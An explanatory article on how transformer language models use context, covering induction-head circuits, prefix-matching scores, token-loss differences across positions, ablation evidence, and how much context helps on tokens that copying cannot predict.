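# What transformer language models learn beyond induction-style copying

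## What is induction-style copying, and what would count as learning beyond it?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text one token at a time. A common word is usually a single token, a rarer word is split into several, and punctuation marks are tokens too. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Almost all large language models today are transformers, neural networks whose distinctive part, the attention head, carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones.

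Researchers score a prediction by its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. Giving the correct token a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6.

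Transformers predict late tokens better than early ones, partly because five hundred tokens into a text, the language, the subject and most of the names have already appeared. The weights stay fixed while the model processes a prompt, so the improvement has to come from the text itself. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning, though "learning" may be too strong a word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the context may only help a model locate an ability it acquired in training.

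The term "in-context learning" is used for two different measurements. The first, few-shot learning, is how often a model completes a task correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. For example, the prompt might give several English words with their French translations, then one more English word to translate. The second compares the model's loss at different positions across thousands of ordinary documents. It is usually summarised as the token-loss difference, the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th, which is positive when longer context helps. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic preferred the loss measurement because it is more general, though they conceded that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. They also believed the two were correlated on average. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) later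 found in 12 models that the two depend on largely different attention heads, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

### The induction circuit

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. An attention head reads from the streams of earlier positions and writes to the stream of the current one.

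An attention head makes two separate calculations. The first determines which positions the head takes information from. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to it, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position gets (the shares add up to 1). The second determines what information the head takes from those positions and how that changes the prediction. Induction depends on this separation, because it lets a head select a position for one reason and take information unrelated to that reason.

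Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in toy transformers with two layers of attention heads and no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each position separately in a normal transformer. If every word in "Mrs Petrov missed the train, so the firm sent a car for Mrs" is one token, the circuit predicts the next word as follows.

A previous-token head in the first layer attends from every position to the one just before it. At "Petrov" it records that the preceding token was "Mrs", and at "missed" it records that the preceding token was "Petrov". It does this on any text, with or without names.

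The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at the final "Mrs" encodes the current token, while its keys encode the token that came before each position, not the token at that position. The query therefore matches the key at "Petrov", which carries the record "preceded by Mrs". As a result, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs", which is the useful one for predicting what comes next.

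The head then carries forward the identity of the token it attends to. At the final "Mrs", it adds a vector to the stream that raises the logit of "Petrov" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), making "Petrov" more likely as the next token. In the standard notation, the circuit completes [A][B] ... [A] with [B]. Inductive copying is the prediction that whatever followed the current token earlier will follow it again.

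The rule works for any A and B, so a model can apply it to a name that never occurred in training. It also ignores meaning. The example sentence contains "the train" and then "the firm", so at the second "the" the circuit wrongly raises the logit for "train". Olsson and colleagues found a similar error in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Once induction heads had formed, their model was worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Other parts of the network contribute to the same logits, so the model can still predict the right word when the circuit is wrong. When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special token at the start and do nothing.

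This circuit needs at least two layers of attention. A single head computes its attention from the contents of the two positions it compares, and those positions have no information in common until an earlier head has written "Mrs" into the stream at "Petrov", as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also explains. One-layer transformers have cruder copying heads, which raise the probability of tokens that have appeared before and could plausibly fit, regardless of how the text used them last time.

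Different mechanisms can produce the same induction behaviour. Olsson and colleagues report signs of another one in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one.

Real induction heads also seem to follow the rule only approximately. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested this in two-layer attention-only models and described the results in a comment published with the Olsson paper. He replaced a head's actual attention with an idealised version and measured how much this recovered of the loss difference between keeping the head and removing it. For the previous-token head, attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to exact [A][B] ... [A] matches (with the first token as the fallback)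 recovered about 65%, and letting the match extend over two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution is therefore unexplained, even though these are almost the simplest models that can have one. Scherlis also noticed that the copying step included some fuzzy matching between tokens of similar meaning. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex still in larger models with many layers and MLPs, but its core is still retrieval by matching a repeated subsequence.

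### How researchers find induction heads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, because nobody can yet read the circuit directly off the weights of a large model. The head has to attend to the token that induction would copy, which they call prefix matching, and its output has to raise that token's logit.

The prefix-matching score puts a number on the attention half of this definition. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, whose experiment consists of training models with no reward for inductive copying, use the following version. Draw $s$ random tokens and then repeat them without the last one, to get $r_1 r_2 \dots r_s r_1 r_2 \dots r_{s-1}$. The second copy of $r_i$ stands at position $s+i$. An induction head at that position should attend to $r_{i+1}$ in the first copy, which stands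 at position $i+1$. The score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is the average share of attention that goes to the right place:

$$\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{(l,h)}_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A^{(l,h)}_{j,k}$ is the attention that the head gives from position $j$ to position $k$. With $s = 4$ there are three such shares to average, and a head whose shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8.

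Ordinary text would be a poor basis for this test. In "salt and pepper ... salt and", a model can predict "pepper" from its training alone, without using the earlier occurrence. A head might also attend to "pepper" simply because it is the kind of word that tends to follow, which is how the crude copying heads work. Random tokens rule out both possibilities because no token is a more plausible successor than any other, so only the repetition indicates what comes next. Elhage and colleagues considered this probably the hardest possible test for an induction head, as the sequences look nothing like the training text.

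The best heads in eight small open models score between 0.869 and 0.978 in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), far above the roughly 0.011 for a random head. The cut-off for counting induction heads is a judgment call, since Olsson and colleagues said that their measurements form a continuum. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head above 0.3 as an induction head, Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model, and Şahin and colleagues report how many exceed 0.8. So one shouldn't compare counts of induction heads across papers without checking the cut-off.

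A more serious limitation is that the prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not what it does next. Olsson and colleagues had a separate copying score, from −1 to 1, for how far a head's output favours the token it attends to. Later work often drops it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends the omission by citing an earlier pruning experiment, in which copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. If nearly every head copies a little, only prefix matching singles out induction heads. Using prefix matching alone is reasonable for finding candidates, but it is weaker evidence that a particular head copies, since a head can attend to the right token and barely favour it in its output. For example, one head that Olsson and colleagues studied in a 13-billion-parameter model, which translates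 on ordinary text, has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20.

### From exact copies to answers the context lacks

Exact copying is the "Mrs Petrov" case, and you can recognise it from the text alone. A position is induction-predictable if the correct next token also followed the current token earlier in the context. A single repeated word doesn't qualify, because the pair has not appeared before.

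Some distinct tokens are nearly the same. For example, "National" with a space in front and "National" without one are separate entries in the vocabulary, but Şahin and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.84 between the model's vectors for the two, where 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction. Training that rewards copying one of them might well teach the model to produce the other, so the researchers treat near-matches separately from exact ones.

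Fuzzy copying extends the same idea to the pattern [A\*][B\*] ... [A] followed by [B], where A\* and B\* merely resemble A and B in some internal representation. Olsson and colleagues describe a translation head that does this. On a passage that appears in English, French and German, it attends to the word in the earlier language that corresponds to the word that should come next, and its attention jumps back and forth where the word order differs. Its direct effect on the logits is imperfect but generally favours the correct translation.

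Their other example uses lines of made-up text, each of which follows one of four templates (such as a month and then an animal) and ends in a number that identifies the template. At the end of "January bird", the head attends mostly to the line with "April fish" and not to the one with "grey bird", even though "grey bird" also contains the word "bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to correct positions.

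In the template task, only the match is abstract. The answer is a number already in the context, so the head can copy it unchanged. In translation, the output changes as well, and the correct English word need not have appeared earlier in the context.

Few-shot tasks are usually divided into extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt, and abstractive tasks, where the model has to supply it. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) bases the division on whether the answer's exact tokens are in the context or the model must retrieve the answer from what it stored in pretraining. Şahin and colleagues take their version of the division from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which assembled a large set of such tasks, including one with 197 country-capital pairs and one with 2,398 antonym pairs.

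Their extractive example is the prompt "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:". The task is to give the first item of the list, so the answer is "pen". Inductive copying would instead predict "foil", because the current token is a colon and "foil" followed the earlier colon. The extractive category therefore includes tasks that this simple circuit can't solve, even though the answer appears in the prompt.

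In the abstractive example, the prompt is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" and the answer is "Cairo". Inductive copying of what followed the earlier colons would favour "Athens" or "Beijing". To answer "Cairo", a model has to infer from the examples that the task is naming capitals, then recall Egypt's capital from its weights, since it isn't in the context. This is about the clearest case of in-context learning beyond exact copying.

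Some tasks labelled "abstractive" are less clear-cut. Turning "silver" into "Silver" counts as abstractive under the exact-token definition because the capitalised token is absent from the prompt, but it is close to copying. In sentiment tasks, judging whether a film review is positive or negative requires more than copying, but there are only two possible answers. With ten examples drawn at random from a balanced set, the right label is missing from the prompt only about once in a thousand times. A model that merely repeats labels it has just seen will be right fairly often.

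### Where the border is in dispute

Olsson and colleagues attribute fuzzy copying to induction heads. They defined these heads narrowly, by literal copying of random sequences, and then found heads that met this definition and also translated or matched templates. They suggest that literal copying may be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as repetition can be seen as translation from English to English. Or the head may always perform the same operation, with results that depend on its input from earlier layers. For example, if those layers represent an English word and its French equivalent alike, a head that matches representations will match across languages. Olsson and colleagues said they could not prove either explanation from the mechanism.

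It's hard to say where the broad usage stops. The fuzzy formula also covers the capital-city task, with China as A\*, Beijing as B\*, Egypt as A and Cairo as B. If "similar in some representation" can include "stands in the same relation", then almost any use of examples is induction, and the claim that induction explains in-context learning rules out very little.

Later researchers have mostly defined induction more narrowly. Yin and Steinhardt separate induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples show. They find that the two groups hardly overlap, although heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Şahin and colleagues reserve "inductive copying" for the token-level operation and give other heads their own names, including concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The word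 "induction" in that name still reflects the resemblance that Olsson and colleagues noticed. But the narrow definition seems decisively better for testing, because anyone can check whether a position is induction-predictable by scanning the text for the earlier pair. Checking for fuzzy copying requires choosing a similarity measure and a threshold.

### The hypothesis under test

This line of research began with the hypothesis that induction heads supply most in-context learning in transformers of every size. Olsson and colleagues, who proposed it, called their support for it "preliminary and indirect evidence". The full hypothesis uses induction in a broad, fuzzy sense that includes completing approximate patterns. Circuits that do this with the same mechanism as the two-layer induction circuit, or a similar one, would account for most of what large models gain from context.

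"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads account for most of the gain from context separately for each class of model. For small attention-only models, it rates the evidence strong and causal, because removing induction heads removes almost all of the gain. For small models with MLPs, it rates the evidence medium but still causal. For large models, the evidence is correlational, with no removal experiments on the full-scale models. The main correlation is that induction heads form in the same short stretch of training in which the gain from context appears. The paper's main concern is that larger models have room for many kinds of cooperation between heads in different layers. If these all form at the same time, other combinations of heads could together account for more of the gain than induction does.

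The hypothesis concerns the share of in-context learning that induction heads account for, where in-context learning means the reduction in loss that context provides, averaged over the tokens of ordinary text. It could still be true if a model answered every capital-city prompt without any help from an induction head, provided that such predictions account for only a small part of that reduction.

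## How does loss at different positions show what a model gets from its context?

To test a hypothesis about how much context reduces loss, researchers first have to measure the reduction. The loss on a single token is no use for this, because it depends mostly on whether the next token happens to be an easy one, such as the second half of a common word. Researchers therefore run the model on thousands of texts and average the loss at each position separately:

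$$\bar{L}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_t^{(n)}$$

Let $L_t^{(n)}$ be the loss at position $t$ in text $n$, and let $\bar{L}(t)$ be its average over $N$ texts. Plotting $\bar{L}(t)$ against $t$ gives the model's per-position loss curve. A model that used only the current token would have a roughly flat curve, since predicting the next token from the current one alone is about as hard at position 500 as at position 50. The drop in the curve therefore measures what the model gains from the earlier text.

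### How loss falls with position

An appendix to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) plots these curves of loss by position for transformers of different sizes. Olsson and colleagues credit Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues with the approach, though the 2020 paper is best known for showing that loss falls predictably as models, datasets and computing budgets grow.

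Within a context of 1,024 tokens, loss fell as a power law of position. For the largest of the six models with a fitted curve, the fit is

$$\bar{L}(T) \approx 2.3 + 5.4\,T^{-0.62}$$

where $T$ is the position. The 2.3 is the loss that the curve approaches, and the other term is what more context could still remove. Each doubling of the position cuts that term by about 35%, so the benefit of extra text shrinks quickly. Going from 50 tokens to 100 lowers the fitted loss by 0.17 nats, while going from 500 to 550 lowers it by less than 0.01.

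Kaplan and colleagues didn't settle why the curve has this shape. It might come from language itself, where correlations between words also seem to weaken as a power law of the distance between them. Or it might be a general feature of the architecture and its training.

Plotting loss by token position can reveal differences that an average over all positions would hide. For example, Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

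A high loss on the first few tokens, though, may reflect what the model was trained for rather than how well a model of its size could do. Fairly small transformers trained on contexts of only eight tokens beat the largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts at these positions, because the small models could devote all their capacity to early positions.

Kaplan and colleagues also followed the curve of a 774-million-parameter model during training. It learned short-range information first and longer-range correlations only later.

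### From a curve to one number

Olsson and colleagues reduced the curve to a single number, the token-loss difference:

$$\Delta = \bar{L}(50) - \bar{L}(500)$$

They chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily", in their own words. Their test texts were 512 tokens long, so position 500 is near the end. By position 50 the language and the type of document are usually clear, so the difference mostly leaves out those easy gains. (Their formal definition, which they call the in-context learning score, subtracts in the opposite order, so that a more negative score is better.)

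If the loss is 0.4 nats lower at position 500 than at position 50, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500, on average (geometric mean).

### The jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues tracked this number over a single training run for each of 34 transformers. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and a second set of them was trained only on books. The six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained a few more models to test a change to the architecture.

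In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed near that level. For the large models, the rise came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. The one-layer models never gained much from context.

Before the jump, loss largely stopped improving past about token 50, whereas afterward it kept falling well beyond that point, so the jump isn't an artifact of choosing positions 50 and 500.

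Induction heads formed in the same window, except, again, in the one-layer models. The overall training loss curve also had a visible bump there, the only place where it did not flatten steadily. A change has to affect a great many tokens to be visible in that curve. Olsson and colleagues point out that even learning an ability like arithmetic would have only a microscopic effect on the curve.

The phase change may also explain an older anomaly. Kaplan and colleagues excluded one-layer transformers from some of their trends because the data had a noticeable lump between one layer and two. Olsson and colleagues think it quite plausible that the one-layer models differed because they had no induction heads.

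### Why the difference is nearly the same in every model

The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 settles at about the same value across models, near 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. This is odd, since larger models predict tokens better at every position. When Olsson and colleagues replaced position 500 with the last position of an 8,192-token context, and position 50 with various others, the difference still varied only slightly between models.

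The curves Kaplan and colleagues published two years earlier imply much the same thing. Their six fits give a loss 0.32 to 0.36 nats lower at position 500 than at position 50, although the fitted loss at position 500 drops from about 4.2 in the smallest model to 2.4 in the largest.

In the Olsson study, most of the larger models' advantage over smaller ones appears within the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes reduce their loss by a similar amount. One possible reason is that larger models store more information about the world and so need less from the text.

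Models with the same difference in loss may still differ in ability, however. Removing 0.4 nats from a loss that is already low is probably harder, because the easy improvements are gone. Within one training run, too, loss at position 50 keeps falling after the jump, so a model that still does 0.4 nats better at position 500 may be using additional mechanisms by then. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training. They couldn't explain why the growing ability and the growing difficulty balance so closely.

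### Moving the jump by changing the architecture

The simplest explanation for the shared timing is that induction heads cause the jump, but the heads and the jump could both result from the model first learning to combine heads in different layers. The timing is also known less precisely for the full-scale models, which have only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for each small model.

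Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. An ordinary induction head relies on a previous-token head for the record that "Mrs" came before "Petrov". In the modified models, which they call "smeared key" models, every key is a mixture of the key at its own position and the key at the position before:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

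Each head learns its own $\alpha$ in training, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the key at "Petrov" is almost entirely the key for "Mrs". A query for "Mrs" then makes the head attend to "Petrov" without requiring another layer.

If induction heads cause the phase change, a modified one-layer model should go through it, and deeper modified models might go through it earlier. If induction is only one of several major causes, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The modified one-layer model did go through the phase change, and the modified two-layer model went through it earlier than an unmodified model with the same training.

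This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers made induction easier and the gain from context changed with it. They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain, but they reported the experiment only for models with one and two layers. A large model could have the same mechanism and still get much of its gain from other mechanisms.

### Removing the heads

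The most direct evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed one attention head at a time from the small models and measured how the token-loss difference changed. They ran more than 50,000 of these ablations across all the heads and snapshots they tested.

For each removal, they ran the model twice. In the first run, they recorded where every head attended. In the second, they replaced one head's output with zeros and forced all heads to attend to the same places as before. This measures what the head's output contributes to the prediction, but not its influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore look unimportant in this test even when the induction circuit depends on it.

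In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference depended on induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. These models are fairly easy to interpret because their logits are close to a sum of contributions from individual heads. The only other contribution depends on the current token alone, so it can't use context.

MLPs make the results of removing attention heads harder to interpret. Removing a head can disrupt neurons in a later MLP even if the head had no meaningful role in using context. An MLP may also rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing one at a time makes both look unimportant.

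Olsson and colleagues also found exceptions they couldn't explain. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that wasn't an induction head had an effect similar to reversing the phase change.

They didn't do the same for the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove and each test takes more computation, so the computation needed for a complete set of ablations grows faster than model size.

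Olsson and colleagues also graded each line of evidence separately for the claim that induction heads account for most of the gain from context:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form during the jump | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| A change of architecture moves the jump | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
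| Removing induction heads reduces the gain | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No grade |
| Some induction heads also do abstract matching | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help with later tokens | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
| Large models resemble small ones | No grade | No grade | Analogy |

The weaker claim, that induction heads provide at least some of the gain, is better supported, because the ablations are strong causal evidence for it in both kinds of small model.

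For large models, the main evidence is timing, and the claim about most of the gain also relies on their resemblance to small models. The size of the jump adds little. If a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have about the same token-loss difference despite very different abilities, an equal difference is weak evidence that they use context in the same way.

### Keeping track of individual tokens

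The token-loss difference doesn't show which tokens a model predicts well. To record this, Olsson and colleagues took one token at a random position from each of 10,000 texts and measured the loss of every snapshot of every model on those same tokens. A snapshot's 10,000 losses form its per-token loss vector. Two snapshots with the same average loss have different vectors if they predict different tokens well.

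Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting the 10,000-dimensional vectors along the first two of these directions shows each training run as a path on a flat plot. The path turned sharply during the phase change in models with more than one layer, but not in the one-layer model.

A turn in the path means that the model has started improving on a different mix of tokens. If it were only improving faster on the same tokens, it would move faster along the same path.

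The plot doesn't show which tokens those are, so Olsson and colleagues compared losses before and after the phase change on the opening of *Harry Potter*. They found that most of the changes were at tokens that the text repeats. For example, "The Dursleys" takes four tokens, and the model became much better at predicting the last of them, "leys", once the phrase had already appeared. They called this passage a single anecdote.

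The loss vectors allowed a more systematic test. For each small model, the researchers subtracted the loss vector at the start of the phase change from the one at the end to get the direction in which the model's predictions had changed. They then compared this direction with the change in losses from removing a particular head. For induction heads, the two changes pointed in opposing directions (their dot product was negative), so removing these heads partly undid what the model had learned during the phase change. This links the heads to the same tokens whose predictions improved, which the token-loss difference alone could not do.

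### What one average leaves out

The token-loss difference can rise when a model gets worse. In the small attention-only models, removing most heads other than induction heads increased it. If the loss goes from 4.0 to 4.3 at position 50 but only from 3.6 to 3.7 at position 500, the difference rises from 0.4 to 0.6, though the model is worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge of language or the context, so the context helps more when damage impairs the general knowledge. It's worth checking the two losses separately before treating a higher difference as an improvement.

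Plotting the whole curve solves that problem, but two models can have the same curve and still use context differently. Suppose that a quarter of the tokens at position 500 complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the text. One model might use the context to cut its loss by 1.6 nats on those tokens and by nothing on the rest. Another might cut its loss by 0.4 nats on every token. The average reduction is 0.4 nats for both models, and if the same holds at other positions, their curves are identical. Yet copying alone could explain the first model's improvement, but not the second's.

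An average also gives little weight to rare abilities. If a model learns something that lowers its loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000, its average loss falls by only 0.0005 nats. Completing a list of countries and capitals could easily be that rare in ordinary text, which may partly explain why the token-loss difference is a poor guide to few-shot accuracy.

A sudden jump in the average is ambiguous for a similar reason. Ordinary text repeats itself a lot, so a model that learns to copy improves on many tokens at once, and the average jumps even if every other use of context is developing gradually or not at all. Şahin and colleagues later found that the jump disappears in a normally trained model when they measure only tokens that inductive copying could not have predicted.

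## What does context still contribute where copying cannot help?

To measure what a model gains from context apart from copying, researchers can sort the positions in a text by whether copying could have produced the right token, then look at the loss on each group. Şahin and colleagues sort the positions using a rule based on repeated pairs of tokens.

### Marking the copyable positions

Position $j$ is induction-predictable if it belongs to the set of positions that complete an earlier pair:

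$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i \text{ with } 1 < i < j \,\}$$

All other positions are non-extractive.

If each word in "the Dursleys had a son and the Dursleys had a secret" is one token, the rule marks three of the eleven tokens. These are the second "Dursleys", the second "had" and the second "a", because each forms a pair with the word before it that has already appeared. The rule doesn't mark "secret", because the earlier "a" came before "son". It doesn't mark the second "the" either, because "and the" is a new pair, even though "the" has appeared before.

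Şahin and colleagues applied the rule to 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. The rule marked 31.7% of these tokens, using contexts of up to 2,048 tokens.

A second version of the rule also catches near-matches, such as "National" with and without a space in front. It replaces "the same token" with "a token whose input vector is similar enough":

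$$\cos(e_{x_{i-1}}, e_{x_{j-1}}) > 0.3 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(e_{x_i}, e_{x_j}) > 0.3$$

where $e_x$ is the vector that the model starts from for token $x$. At this threshold, each token counts as equal to about its four nearest neighbours on average, and the rule marks 52.5% of the training tokens. Şahin and colleagues considered comparing spellings instead, but that would have treated many more pairs as equal and still missed some with similar vectors. They chose a strict threshold on purpose. It makes them more confident that the remaining positions offer nothing to copy, at the price of discarding many positions that copying could not have solved.

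About a fifth of all tokens are copyable under the second rule but not the first, so any estimate of how much context contributes beyond copying depends a good deal on which rule one uses.

Both versions exclude only the copying of pairs. If a text mentions "Mrs Petrov" and later "Anna Petrov", the second "Petrov" counts as non-extractive because the pair "Anna Petrov" is new. But a model could still give "Petrov" a higher probability because the name has already appeared, as the cruder copying heads of one-layer transformers do. So an improvement on non-extractive positions may still come from repeating earlier words.

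### Repeated pairs that a model would predict anyway

The rule has the opposite problem with common phrases. After "of", a model will give "the" a high probability whether or not "of the" has appeared earlier in the text. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) excludes such pairs by counting a token as an "associative recall hit" only if it completes a pair that has appeared earlier in the context but at most 1,250 times in the training data.

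These hits make up only 6.4% of tokens in the Pile. The exact-match rule marks five times as many, so most repeated pairs are probably common phrases, though the two figures come from different training setups.

Arora and colleagues wanted to know why gated-convolution models, a cheaper alternative to transformers, still predicted text slightly worse. A convolution combines earlier tokens using filters that stay the same for every text, while attention works out afresh which positions matter. The researchers split the gap between the two kinds of model by token:

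$$\text{share of the gap due to hits} = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{hits}} \cdot n_{\text{hits}}}{\Delta L \cdot n}$$

Here $\Delta L_{\text{hits}}$ is the difference between the two models' losses on the hits, $\Delta L$ is the difference on all tokens, and $n_{\text{hits}}$ and $n$ are the numbers of tokens. On average, hits accounted for 82% of the gap in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss).

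A transformer with 125 million parameters had a loss of 0.77 nats on hits, while Hyena, a gated-convolution model with 158 million parameters, had a loss of 1.61. Because hits make up only 6.4% of tokens, that difference adds about 0.05 nats to Hyena's average loss, which accounts for the entire difference between the two models' averages. Their losses on the other tokens were nearly equal, at 2.52 and 2.51 nats. Even a transformer with 70 million parameters did better on hits than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

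The comparison shows that gated-convolution models use context about as well as transformers do on the 93.6% of tokens outside the hits, not that context matters little there. Similar performance wasn't guaranteed, since a convolution model without gating was well behind on those tokens, with a loss of 2.80 nats. Arora and colleagues also point out that models often need to recall something fuzzier than an exact pair, such as a synonym, and under their rule those cases fall among the other tokens.

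*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) tests transformers against hybrid models, which combine attention with a more efficient mechanism. For each $n$ from 1 to 16, it marks the tokens that complete a repeat of an earlier $n$-token sequence. (The exact-match rule is the case $n = 2$.) The hybrids predicted better than the transformers overall, but their advantage shrank quickly as $n$ grew and was close to zero on long repeated sequences, so it evidently doesn't come from copying long passages.

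### How loss can fall when no token gets easier

The average loss at a position depends on how many of its tokens are copyable, as well as on how well the model predicts each kind. If $p_t$ is the share of texts in which the token at position $t$ is copyable, and $C_t$ and $N_t$ are the average losses on copyable and other tokens, then

$$L_t = p_t C_t + (1 - p_t) N_t$$

As an invented example, suppose the loss is always 1 nat on copyable tokens and 3 nats on others. If the share of copyable tokens rises from 0.10 at an early position to 0.35 at a later one, the average loss falls from 2.80 to 2.30 nats, even though neither kind of token became easier to predict. This 0.5-nat drop is larger than the 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues found between positions 50 and 500.

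A rising copyable share is what one would expect in any ordinary collection of text, because every additional token adds a pair that a later one can repeat. The token-loss difference therefore consists of three terms:

$$L_{50} - L_{500} = (p_{500} - p_{50})(\bar N - \bar C) + \bar p\,(C_{50} - C_{500}) + (1 - \bar p)(N_{50} - N_{500})$$

where a bar means the average of the two positions. The first term is the composition effect, the part that comes from the changing mix of tokens. The second measures whether copyable tokens themselves get easier, and the third does the same for the rest.

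Copyable tokens have a low loss partly because the model copies them, so the first term, the composition effect, includes much of the benefit of copying and isn't simply an error to correct for. A model that couldn't copy would have a higher $C$, and the same change in the mix would lower its average loss by less.

Only the third term bears on learning beyond copying, but it too covers a changing mix of tokens. The first "of the" in a text is non-extractive and easy to predict, while every later one is copyable. As a text goes on, more of the common phrases become copyable, so the remaining non-extractive tokens are harder to predict on average.

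Suppose that, of 100 tokens at an early position, 10 are copyable, 20 complete common phrases for the first time with a loss of 1 nat each, and the other 70 have a loss of 3.5 nats each. The 90 non-extractive tokens have an average loss of 2.94 nats. At a later position, 15 of the 20 common phrases have already appeared, so the tokens that complete them are now copyable, and the remaining 75 non-extractive tokens have an average loss of 3.33 nats. The average rises by almost 0.4 nats even though the model predicts every token as well as before. A flat curve for non-extractive tokens could therefore hide a real gain from context.

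*Forgetting Transformer* (2025) notes, relatedly, that the slope of a loss curve measures the use of context only if the tokens at different positions are equally hard to predict. Its evaluation texts approximately meet this condition because the dataset shifts each sequence by a random amount, which keeps the beginnings of documents from piling up at early positions. The shift makes positions comparable when all tokens are included, but it doesn't make the non-extractive tokens comparable, because they are a different selection at every position.

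### The early jump, without the copyable tokens

Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way on the Pile. Its token-loss difference rose suddenly early in training, as it did in the models Olsson and colleagues studied. In two further runs with different random seeds, the difference peaked at 0.45 nats after 1,600 training steps, or about 3.4 billion tokens, and then stayed around 0.42.

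In samples where neither the 50th nor the 500th token was induction-predictable, the difference grew gradually instead. It also grew gradually in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, under both the exact rule and the similarity threshold.

An ordinary model learns to use context where copying a pair would not give the answer, and it keeps learning this after the jump ends. The jump in the usual measure mainly reflects the copyable tokens, which fits the decomposition. Once induction heads form, $C_t$ drops sharply, and the average falls more at position 500 than at position 50 because $p_t$ is larger there.

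The result also weakens the argument from timing that Olsson and colleagues relied on for large models. Induction heads and the jump appear together, but if the jump consists mostly of copying, we can infer little from it about when the model learns to use context in other ways.

### Giving the same tokens more text

Researchers can avoid the composition effect by testing the same tokens with different amounts of preceding text, so that the mix of tokens is the same at every context length. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, using about 220,000 test tokens from old books.

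Its average perplexity stopped improving once it had about 2,000 tokens of context. (LSTMs could use only about 200, according to *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018).) But some tokens continued to benefit from more distant text:

- Tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier kept getting easier all the way to 8,000 tokens of context. The model could only have copied these from far away.
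- The later pieces of split words improved up to about 5,000 tokens. For example, "Trocadero" becomes "Tro", "cade" and "ro", and the last two are much easier to predict if the name has come up before.
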